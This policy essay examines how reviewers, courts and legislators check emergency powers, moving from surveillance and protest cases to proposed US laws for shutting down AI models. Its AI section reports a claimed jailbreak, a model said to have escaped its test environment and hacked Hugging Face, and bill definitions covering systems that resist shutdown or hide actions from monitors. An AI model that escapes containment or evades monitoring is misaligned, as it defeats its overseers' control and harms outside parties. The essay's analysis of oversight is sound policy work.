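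David Anderson, the reviewer from 2011 to 2017, carried out the closest British equivalent of the American phone-records study. In 2016 Parliament was debating the Investigatory Powers Bill, which would give a clearer legal basis to several "bulk" powers to collect data about large numbers of people, most of them not suspects. The opposition Labour Party wanted an independent check of the government's claim that the agencies needed these powers. Anderson recruited a barrister with experience of challenging secret evidence, a technical expert and a former head of police intelligence.

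Anderson's team studied about sixty cases supplied by the agencies, read internal documents and questioned officials. For each power, they asked whether it had helped and whether another method could have done the job. They found that alternatives sometimes existed but were often slower, riskier, more expensive or more intrusive. Anderson concluded that the agencies had a proven operational case for three of the four powers: intercepting messages in bulk, acquiring communications records in bulk, and holding large sets of personal data. He called the case for the fourth, hacking equipment on a large scale, distinct but "not yet proven" because the agencies had not yet done it.

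Anderson and the American board examined different programmes, which may explain why his finding on communications records was favourable and the board's was not. The NSA had approved fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012, while MI5, Britain's domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to use its records in 2015. The NSA kept its data for five years and MI5 for one. MI5 relied on its records far more, so Anderson had more experience to examine, although frequent use doesn't prove that a power is useful.

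His favourable verdict is still weaker evidence than the American board's unfavourable one, because the agencies supplied the cases in both reviews. He reduced this problem by reading the agencies' internal papers. The government also asked him only whether the powers were useful, and left Parliament to decide whether they were worth the intrusion.

### Review without restraint

Critics object that a reviewer with no power to stop drastic measures may only make them look respectable. Ministers can point to the review when they ask for renewal and ignore its recommendations afterwards. David Dyzenhaus has this worry about checks that exist only in name.

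In 1987 Britain's independent reviewer, Viscount Colville, recommended abolishing the power to ban people from Great Britain without a trial. Ministers kept the power, Parliament renewed it every year, and it lapsed only in 1998. During those eleven years the government could truthfully say that an independent expert was reviewing the law.

Other reports have had a larger effect, usually because someone with formal power used them. From 2001 British police could stop and search people in designated areas without suspecting them of anything. The reviewer at the time, Lord Carlile, reported that none of the many thousands of searches had related to a terrorism offence, and that the police sometimes stopped people who were obviously not terrorists. The government kept the power, but in January 2010 the European Court of Human Rights cited his reports when it ruled that the searches violated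 the right to privacy. Ministers suspended the power that summer, and Parliament replaced it with a narrower one in 2012.

Anderson had a more direct influence on legislation. In 2015 he recommended that judges approve interception warrants, which ministers had until then issued alone. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 requires a judge's approval as well as a minister's. The Snowden leaks had already created pressure for reform, as they had with the American phone records, and Anderson gave legislators a detailed proposal.

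The objection is therefore right about what a reviewer can do alone, but a published finding is more useful to a judge or a reluctant legislator than the objection implies. A statute can make the finding harder to ignore by requiring the executive to answer each recommendation in public. It can also allow only a short renewal when the reviewer's report is late or the post is vacant, the same penalty as for a late official report. If such a rule had applied to section 215, a president who wanted a long renewal in 2009 would have had a strong reason to fill the board's empty seats.

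### Judging a threat that never arrived

When a feared harm does not happen, a reviewer with access to secret files can sometimes tell whether officials stopped it or it was never coming. In the Zazi case, the attack never took place, but the threat was real: federal agents found bomb components in Queens, and Zazi later confessed. The files showed which methods had uncovered the threat.

A reviewer can also check claims about what a power would have done. Officials argued that the phone-records programme could have prevented the 2001 attacks by revealing that one of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, was calling an al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego. PCLOB found that the NSA already knew the Yemeni number. The government could have asked American phone companies for records of calls to or from it, without collecting everyone else's. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had a visa to enter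 the United States and had not told the FBI.

It is harder to judge a power that has never proved useful but might one day. Some officials compared the programme to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has broken in. The board answered that the programme had already been tested, and had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010.

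Three misses are less decisive than they sound. If an alarm detects a share *r* of plots, and each plot is an independent test, the chance that it misses three in a row is

$$(1-r)^3$$

A programme that catches half of all plots would miss three in a row only 12.5% of the time, so this one was probably not that good. A programme that catches a tenth of them would miss three in a row 73% of the time. The board would have needed 29 misses in a row, which such a programme would produce less than 5% of the time, to be reasonably confident that this one caught fewer than a tenth.

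Board members disagreed partly about how to handle this uncertainty. Rachel Brand, one of the two dissenters, argued that a preventive programme could be worth keeping even if it had not yet been the key to stopping an attack. The majority relied on the 2004 commission's principle that the executive should have to show that a power "actually materially enhances security". They added that a smaller intrusion might have been worth keeping for a possible future benefit, but a record of nearly everyone's calls needed strong proof. The majority's rule seems better for a power that runs all the time, since its harms are certain and officials have years to collect evidence. It is less suitable for a single order in a sudden crisis, when nobody has had time to collect any.

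A forecast may also involve no plotters who could leave evidence behind. A reviewer can still find out what officials knew, whether they passed on their experts' doubts, and whether they considered milder measures. These findings show whether the decision was reasonable at the time, though not whether the harm would have happened.

With enough forecasts, a reviewer can also test the forecasters. If an agency issues forty separate warnings and gives each a 25% chance of coming true, about ten should come true. If only one does, the agency has almost certainly been exaggerating, unless its own measures prevented the others. The fairest test therefore uses the warnings nobody acted on. The reviewer has to see all of them, because an agency that selects its own examples will choose the ones that came true.

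## Courts as a check on emergency measures

An independent reviewer can report that officials had no good reason for an order, but a judge can cancel it. However, judges have to wait for somebody to sue, and the measure has often ended before they rule. They can ask three questions about it:

- Was there an emergency?
- Did the statute permit this measure?
- Was the measure proportionate, meaning no harsher than the danger required?

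Judges usually defer most on whether there was an emergency, because the answer depends on a forecast and on intelligence they may not see in full. They defer least on what the statute means, since interpreting laws is their ordinary job. Proportionality falls in between. Judges have to weigh the harm a measure does against the danger, but they can sometimes do this by checking whether the measure fits the government's own account of the danger.

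### Canada's nine-day emergency

American judges often refuse to decide whether an emergency exists. As Diamond explains, they treat a challenge to a declaration as a "political question", which is for the president and Congress to settle. Judges in other common-law countries have also tended to defer. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) calls "reflexive deference" the norm and mentions a famous exception, Lord Atkin's dissent in *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941). The case concerned a wartime regulation that let the British home secretary detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" was hostile. Four of the five judges held that it was enough for the home secretary to think he had reasonable cause, but Atkin thought a court should check whether he did.

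Canadian judges have recently been much stricter. In January 2022, protesters against Covid-19 rules drove hundreds of vehicles into Ottawa and blocked the streets around Parliament, while others blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act of 1988, which no government had used before. It banned some public assemblies and ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people taking part, and the banks froze about 257. Police cleared the Ottawa streets within a week, and the government ended the emergency on 23 February.

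To declare this kind of emergency, the cabinet must believe "on reasonable grounds" that a threat to Canada's security has created a national emergency that no other federal law can deal with effectively. The Act takes its definition of such a threat from the statute that governs CSIS, Canada's security intelligence service. The relevant part requires the threat or use of "serious violence" for a political, religious or ideological purpose.

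The Act also requires an inquiry after each use. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led it, heard from the prime minister and eight other ministers. He reported in February 2023 that the government had met the threshold. In January 2024, however, Judge Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that there had been no national emergency, and three appeal judges unanimously agreed in January 2026. *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal* (Bronskill, 2026) recounts these events.

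Rouleau examined how the government came to act, while the judges decided whether it had acted lawfully. Rouleau thought words such as "threat" and "serious" in the legal test for an emergency left room for reasonable people to disagree. In the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), the judges replied that Parliament had removed much of that room by adopting a precise definition. They accepted that the cabinet deserves a high degree of deference when it chooses whether to declare an emergency, but only once the legal conditions for one exist.

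The government's best evidence of violence came from the border crossing at Coutts, Alberta, where police seized 14 firearms and charged four people with conspiracy to murder. Most of the other evidence concerned economic damage, or what might happen if the protests continued. CSIS had concluded that the protests did not meet its statute's definition of a threat to security. On 14 February Canada's most senior civil servant asked for another assessment, but the government declared the emergency before anyone had produced it. The head of the national police had also written that existing legal tools were not exhausted. The judges could weigh all this by comparing the definition with the evidence the cabinet had, without predicting what the protesters would have done next.

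Parliament had deliberately made this possible. Under the previous law, the War Measures Act, the government's proclamation was "conclusive evidence" of the emergency, so judges had nothing to review. The first draft of the 1988 Act required only that the cabinet be "of the opinion" that an emergency existed. Legislators changed this to "reasonable grounds" so that people could challenge the decision in court. The appeal judges acknowledged that the government's case for deference might have succeeded if Parliament had left "public order emergency" undefined. Legislators can therefore do much to determine how closely courts review emergency decisions, though the judges in *Liversidge* read almost the same words as leaving the decision entirely to the minister.

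The government accuses the lower courts of judging its decision with "20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). Mosley had made this argument easier by writing that he might have agreed with the cabinet had he been at the table. The appeal judges answered that a judge can also make mistakes under pressure, and that the test is whether the decision was reasonable given the law and the facts at the time. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in October 2026. The schedule in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists filings until May 2027, so the final ruling will come more than five years after the nine-day emergency.

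### Steel mills and tariffs

A court can reject an emergency measure without disputing the emergency. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman feared that a steel strike would cut off supplies of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over the mills. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed this. Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and decided against it. The ruling led directly to the strike that Truman had wanted to prevent, which lasted 53 days.

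The U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, followed the same pattern. President Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. Six of the nine justices held that the power to regulate imports doesn't include the power to tax them. The law lists nine things a president may do, such as "block" or "prohibit" imports, and none raises revenue. Government lawyers could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The three dissenters thought a tariff was an ordinary way to regulate imports.

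The justices did not have to decide whether a trade deficit is an "unusual and extraordinary threat", a question the government maintained was not for courts. The government also argued that judges should read emergency statutes generously because these laws are meant to let presidents respond to the unexpected. Chief Justice Roberts rejected this argument, but only two colleagues joined that part of his opinion. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The majority therefore neither created a special rule for emergency powers nor relaxed the usual rules for an emergency.

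The main weakness of such a ruling is that the government can look for another statute. Other American trade laws allow tariffs within limits, such as a maximum rate of 15% for 150 days. Moving a measure from an open-ended power to a limited one is still progress. But where Congress has required only a declaration, as in the nearly 100 provisions that Diamond counts, a judge who won't review the declaration may have no legal limit left to enforce.

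Who is suing also matters. The tariff cases were brought by small businesses and twelve states, which could use every argument in American constitutional and administrative law. According to the blog Notice & Comment, foreigners with few ties to the United States have fewer arguments and often less money to pursue them, and judges worry more about executive action with domestic effects. A domestic company that receives an emergency order is therefore better placed than most people to challenge it.

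### Detention without trial in Britain

In *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the British case on proportionality, foreign terrorism suspects challenged their detention. Parliament had let the home secretary hold them indefinitely because Britain could not deport them, usually for fear that they might be tortured at home. The first detentions were on 19 December 2001. On 16 December 2004, the House of Lords ruled by eight votes to one that the power was unlawful under human rights law. The suspects' detention later came before the European Court of Human Rights.

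Most of the judges, though not Lord Hoffmann, deferred on whether there was an emergency. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, called this a "pre-eminently political judgment" and gave great weight to the view of ministers and Parliament.

The judges were much less deferential about the detentions themselves, because these did not fit the government's description of the danger. The government accepted that some British citizens were also a threat, and an official review committee had heard that nearly half of the people under suspicion were British. Yet ministers did not think it necessary to detain British suspects without trial. The foreign suspects could also leave prison if they agreed to leave the country, and one had gone to France. It made little sense to let these men go free abroad if they were too dangerous to be free under surveillance in London.

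Judges don't need secret intelligence to notice this kind of inconsistency, and a government can't easily blame their lack of expertise. This check is limited, however, because a government can remove the inconsistency by applying a measure to more people. In March 2005 Parliament replaced detention with "control orders", milder measures such as curfews and restrictions on visitors, which ministers could also impose on British citizens.

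Canadian judges also considered proportionality. *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the Federal Court of Appeal's summary of its ruling, explains that the assembly ban criminalised people who came to protest even if they did not breach the peace. The order to banks also failed because it made them hand over customers' information without a warrant or a clear procedure. Both findings concerned how the government had acted, so they would have mattered even if the judges had accepted that there was an emergency.

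### What had happened before the judges ruled

| Measure | Start | Ruling | Interval | Situation by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | 8 April 1952 | 2 June 1952 | 55 days | The government still controlled the mills |
| British detentions | 19 December 2001 | 16 December 2004 | 3 years | Some men had spent the whole period in custody |
| Canadian emergency | 14 February 2022 | January 2024 | 23 months | The emergency had been over for 23 months |
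| American tariffs | 1 February 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Just over a year | Importers had been paying for most of that time |

The British detainees won their case but stayed in custody until Parliament changed the law three months later. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so they could only declare that the detention power was incompatible with human rights.

To prevent harm during a long case, a judge can grant interim relief, an order that suspends a measure until the court reaches a final decision. The judge has to choose before anyone knows who is right. In a commercial case in 1986, the American judge Richard Posner expressed the choice as a formula. Let *P* be the probability that the person suing will win, *H*ₚ the harm to that person if the measure stays in force, and *H*_d the harm to the other side if the judge suspends it. The judge should suspend the measure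 if

$$P \times H_p > (1-P) \times H_d$$

Suppose officials close a chemical plant, and its owner has a 70% chance of winning in court but will lose $10 million before the final judgment. Officials say reopening the plant would create a 1% chance of a disaster costing $5 billion, an expected loss of $50 million. The court multiplies the owner's loss by the owner's chance of winning, which gives $7 million, and the expected disaster loss by the officials' 30% chance of winning, which gives $15 million. The second figure is larger, so the plant stays closed even though the order is probably unlawful. If the chance of disaster were 0.4%, the second figure would fall to $6 million and the plant could reopen.

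A judge who simply accepts the official forecast will therefore rarely suspend an order that officials say prevents a catastrophe. The forecast can determine whether the order stays in force until the final ruling, even when that ruling will depend on the wording of a statute.

The tariffs continued for almost nine months after a court first ruled against them. The trade court issued that ruling in May 2025, 56 days after the worldwide tariffs began, which is about as long as the entire steel case took. But the lower courts paused their own rulings during the appeals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). Refunds can repay importers, but they can't bring back customers lost because of higher prices.

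In Canada, the emergency was too short for interim relief. A nurses' group sued on 17 February 2022 and asked the court to suspend the emergency powers, but the government revoked them six days later. Mosley dismissed the request as moot because there was nothing left to suspend, and called it "doomed to failure from the outset", according to CFJC Today's *Judge dismisses bid to halt federal emergency measures, calling issue moot* (2022). He still heard the main challenges, partly because leaving the law uncertain would have a "social cost" the next time a government wanted to use it. His ruling can guide future cabinets, but it came too late to help people whose accounts the banks had frozen.

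Interim relief has sometimes worked. Diamond notes that five American courts suspended the Trump administration's attempt to halt construction of offshore wind farms, despite its national security claims. Another judge blocked the president's use of National Guard troops in Oregon, finding the grounds for it "simply untethered to facts".

### Asking a judge first

If officials need a judge's approval before they act, court delays hold up the officials, and nobody has to live under an unlawful measure for a year while judges consider it. But officials may lose time they need, which makes them more likely to act too late against a real threat.

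Canada mixes the two systems. Its intelligence service, CSIS, needs a warrant before it takes measures against a threat that would limit someone's constitutional rights. But the cabinet can declare an emergency, restrict travel and create new crimes without a judge's approval. The appeal judges mentioned this contrast when they refused to set a lower threshold for declaring an emergency than for action by CSIS.

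Other judges had acted quickly during the protests. On 11 February 2022 an Ontario judge ordered protesters to leave the Ambassador Bridge, an important route to the United States, and police had cleared it by 13 February, the day before the emergency began. In Ottawa, though, a court order on 7 February to silence truck horns did not end the occupation, because the police were badly outnumbered, and a faster ruling would not have changed that.

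Many surveillance laws let officials act first in urgent cases and seek a judge's approval soon afterwards. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can issue an urgent interception warrant without a judge's prior approval, but it lapses unless a judge approves it within three working days. American officials can begin urgent foreign intelligence surveillance but must apply for a court order within seven days. Officials therefore need a judge's approval to continue, even if nobody sues to stop them.

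Prior approval has its own weakness, since the judge usually hears only from the government. America's surveillance court rejected 11 of roughly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. The judges may still have been careful, since they sent some requests back for changes and officials had a reason to drop weak ones. But flaws in an application are hard to find when nobody argues against it. An advocate who has seen the secret evidence can help, as can a full hearing soon after the order takes effect.

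Whether a court should approve an emergency measure before it takes effect depends mainly on whether a later ruling could undo the damage. A factory can reopen after a three-day closure, so prompt review afterwards may be enough. But a later ruling cannot bring back vaccines destroyed under an emergency order. Prior approval also suits an order against one person or company better than a declaration covering a whole country, because a judge can examine the evidence about one factory overnight but could hardly do the same for every danger facing a nation.

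### How much judges should defer

The usual argument for deference is that judges know less than the executive about threats, since they have no intelligence service and may see only one emergency in a career. This is a good reason for judges not to replace an official forecast with their own, but a much weaker reason not to ask how officials reached it. The Canadian judges needed no special knowledge to see that the government had acted without waiting for the assessment it had requested.

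Another argument is that judges don't bear the blame for a disaster. If a court cancels an evacuation order and a dam then breaks, voters will punish the minister, and the judge will keep the job. It seems unfair, and perhaps dangerous, to let the judge overrule the minister. The best reply is that blame also distorts a minister's judgement. Ministers can lose office for failing to prevent one bombing, but seldom for detaining the wrong foreigner. They therefore have a reason to overreact, and a judge with a secure job is useful because he or she is under less of that pressure.

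The case against deference rests mostly on the executive's record. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that military danger justified removing people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. About 120,000 people lost their homes and liberty. In 1983 a judge overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction because government lawyers had not told the justices about official reports that contradicted the army's claims. Past mistakes can also make judges more sceptical of the next claim. In the British detention case, Lord Scott wrote that the public had not forgotten the faulty intelligence used to justify the war in Iraq, though he still gave the government the benefit of the doubt on whether there was an emergency.

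A court can review an emergency measure without relying on hindsight by asking what officials knew at the time, what they left out and whether they told the truth about it. Defenders of deference can argue that critics remember the false alarms, forget the occasions when strong measures were right, and know outcomes that the officials did not. This is a fair objection to judging a forecast by its result, but it doesn't excuse *Korematsu*, because the contradictory reports were already in the government's files.

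Diamond suggests that American judges should take a "harder look" when an administration repeatedly relies on doubtful emergencies or misleads the courts. They could demand more documents, hear witnesses and check whether the stated reason was the real one. Making deference depend on a government's honesty is attractive but difficult in practice, because a judge has to decide how far to trust officials before seeing the documents that would show whether they deserve it. A full investigation also takes time that the people subject to the order may not have.

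Legislators can shorten a court's investigation by requiring officials to record their evidence, including disagreements among their experts, before they issue a declaration or an order. A judge can then read that record the same week the order takes effect. Canada's Emergencies Act requires the government to give Parliament its reasons within seven sitting days after declaring an emergency, which gives officials time to improve those reasons after the decision.

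## Emergency measures proposed or taken against AI systems

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic withdrew two of its models worldwide because of a US government order. Officials had no statute written for the purpose, so they used one designed to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Since then members of Congress, California officials and Anthropic have proposed powers designed for AI. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals.

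### Eighteen days under an export order

On 12 June the Trump administration barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a decision that LawAI, a research institute, calls "unprecedented". Officials worried about how well Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, a law firm's account, traces the order to a claimed "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic could not at the time limit access to American citizens, so it switched off the affected models for everyone, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). On 26 June the government allowed a small group of vetted users to have Mythos 5, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

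This measure was justified by a threat, but officials didn't need an emergency power for it because export controls are available at all times. The checks on emergency powers therefore didn't apply, and nobody had to declare an emergency or show that one existed. Spencer Fane reports that there was no formal process and that customers had no warning.

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, though its fight with the Pentagon over a blacklisting at around the same time showed that it was willing to sue the government. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review, and negotiation restored the models in 18 days, faster than any of the courts that ruled on steel mills, detention, frozen bank accounts or tariffs. A company that expects to need officials' goodwill soon also has a reason to settle, and if it settles,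 no judge reviews the order.

The quick ending could mean that Anthropic fixed a real weakness, or that the danger never justified the order. Outsiders can't easily tell which.

Earlier that month the White House had set up a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release. Officials could examine a model if its developer agreed, but they had no means designed for stopping it. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Most proposals since then are meant to give officials a dedicated way to stop a model.

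### Five federal proposals

Two bills reached the House of Representatives in July 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to shut down an AI system after certain incidents. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed as H.R. 9925 in Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), would let the secretary of commerce stop work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

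In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. The draft would let the government block a model only in narrowly defined circumstances, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act followed within weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two proposals with a revised FRONTIER Act.

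| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | A "covered incident" has occurred | Order a company to stop or restrict a system |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Block a model's release or use |
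| SAFE AI Act, draft | Secretary of commerce | "Serious and immediate danger", in a sponsor's words | Halt a model or block its release |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | None, since every advanced model needs approval | Refuse to let a model be released |

Suppose a company's testers find that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The Kill Switch Act would not let the government act, because no incident has happened. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could stop the company from using the model even internally. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent. The MONITOR regulator could refuse to approve the model's release. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators working inside the company might have found the problem before its own testers did.

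None of the five is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators had a separate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

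### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote a bill with two parts. The first would make large AI companies keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. This part is fairly uncontroversial. The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The second part goes further and would let the government order a shutdown.

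The secretary of homeland security could give such an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds:

- A system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
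- It pursues a goal that nobody intended, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. A forecast alone is therefore never enough, however good the evidence for it. Only the second kind requires harm. The other three are warning signs, so the secretary could act after a system had tried to evade control, even if it had not hurt anyone.

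The sponsors say the bill deals with two incidents from earlier in 2026, one of which was the Anthropic case. If officials' only grounds in June were that a model had worrying abilities and that there was a way around its safeguards, then nothing on the bill's list had happened, and the secretary could not have given the order under the bill. The sponsors' announcement describes a power to shut down a system "that can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the power in the bill.

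The second incident fits better. According to Lieu's office, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol escaped from its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could argue that this happened during testing, but the bill defines red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking place in "a controlled environment", and a system inside another company's computers has left it.

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is also loose, covering any goal that the developer or operator did not intend, however minor the result. AI systems that millions of people use often do things nobody intended, so a secretary who wanted to shut one down could probably find a covered incident within a few days. The main protection against an order based on a trivial incident is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

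The bill could also miss the newest models. It applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If each model counts as a separate technology, a new one would not be covered until the year after it earned that much. The secretary can fix this by updating the definitions by rule, but the newest models are the ones officials understand least. The bill can also do little about models that people have already downloaded, because no company can switch off the copies.

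### An order with no end date

The Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order, and the act itself has no sunset clause. It doesn't require the secretary to state what would have to change before the system could run again. A company can challenge an order, but the steps favour the government:

1. Within 48 hours of the order, the company may ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile.
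2. The secretary has five days to answer. If the secretary doesn't, the law treats the silence as a refusal.
3. The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, as long as it files within 60 days of the order.

The court has no deadline, and it ruled on the Michigan coal plant order almost sixteen months after the government issued it. A company that disobeys in the meantime faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, or $1.2 billion over the 60 days it has to file. Few companies would take that risk, so a mistaken order could easily stay in force after the model was no longer worth selling.

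The orders could have a time limit that the secretary could extend by showing that the fault was still there. This would meet the objection, which supporters could raise, that the orders follow a real event and that automatic expiry might release a dangerous system. A system that has hidden its behaviour from its operators may be just as dangerous after 30 days. The bill does not mention a time limit, which looks more like an omission than a considered choice.

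Other rules in the bill would help anyone who reviewed an order later. The company must keep its records of how the system behaved and preserve the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, so that a shutdown would not destroy it. The secretary must report each order, and the determination behind it, to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

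### How the FRONTIER Act limits its own orders

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July. It has a broader trigger than the Kill Switch Act but puts much stronger limits on the measures that follow.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed causes, such as help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model that evades control. The bill defines an *imminent* catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Under this wording, a risk can be imminent even when the harm is not. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon presents a risk today, even if nobody is likely to try for years. A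 judge might interpret the words more strictly, but drafters who want "imminent" to restrain the secretary should require the harm itself to be imminent.

The limits on duration are clearer. Suppose the secretary stops a model on 1 March with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination of danger. The secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step by explaining in writing why there is no time.

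The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest. The provisional order lapses on 15 April in any case, so to keep the model off after that, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings before then. A final order issued on 10 April would expire on 9 July unless the secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time.

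| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| First order lasts | Until the secretary lifts it | At most 45 days |
| Continuing it | No further step needed | Final order for 90 days, renewable |
| Conditions for lifting it | None required | Stated in the order |
| If the company objects | Answer in five days, or silence counts as refusal | Hearing and decision within 30 days |
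| Notice to Congress | No deadline | Within three days |
| Court review | Available at once | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |

The Kill Switch Act is more generous on court review than the FRONTIER Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, no judge could suspend the order of 1 March until a final order replaced it, which might take six weeks. The court would then have to set a schedule within ten days, and could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Six weeks is a long time for a business to wait for a judge, but the drafters presumably wanted to stop a court from releasing a dangerous model before officials had assembled their evidence.

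The hearing is a weak, partial substitute because the secretary who gave the order also decides the hearing or picks the officer who conducts it. The secretary can also renew the order alone, any number of times, without needing a vote in Congress. American presidents renew national emergencies in much the same way, but the bill requires fresh written findings for each renewal, which a court can examine, and requires the secretary to withdraw an order once the risk has passed.

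The bill would also stop officials from using the route they took in June. No one in the federal government, "including the President", could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except under this section, and a company could sue over any attempt. The clause is designed to prevent what happened in South Africa, where ministers used a disaster statute to avoid the constitution's strict emergency rules. But it applies only if catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the official reason for the restriction. An administration could say it was restricting a model to protect a trade secret or keep an advantage over China, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

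The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" that could see their internal records. If its inspectors found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the secretary. The secretary wouldn't have to wait for their findings or agree with them. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days under the Kill Switch Act, a delay that would make fast emergency powers less useful.

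### Anthropic's draft and its critics

The draft Anthropic circulated in October has nearly the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, and Politico noted that these thresholds mirror California's AI laws. Its list of causes is a little shorter, covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would need a court's approval before blocking a model.

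Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the department would petition a federal court with a detailed case separate from anything the company's evaluators had found. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

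Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model. This is a serious flaw in a rule about weighing harms, though smaller than it first appears. The judge weighs harms only after finding an imminent risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion, and so has already considered the danger. But if the judge then had to choose between a complete ban and a light restriction, the draft's wording would favour the light restriction.

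The rule against deference would matter most in close cases, when experts on biological weapons disagree in good faith about a model. A judge could still find the department's scientists persuasive, but under this draft would have to decide the question independently, even without scientific training.

Critics also think the draft's evaluators would be weak. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk they found within 72 hours. But they could certify themselves, and the companies they assess could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The department could not respond by setting standards, because the draft does not give it that power.

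Hashim argues that the draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, largely because it would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If the draft also replaced the export route, officials could not repeat the June order without first convincing a judge. People who think the June order was arbitrary will consider this an advantage.

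An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that the company had supported since June. The framework Anthropic published that month, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the framework. The company says the draft meets this condition because it would put the framework into law. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

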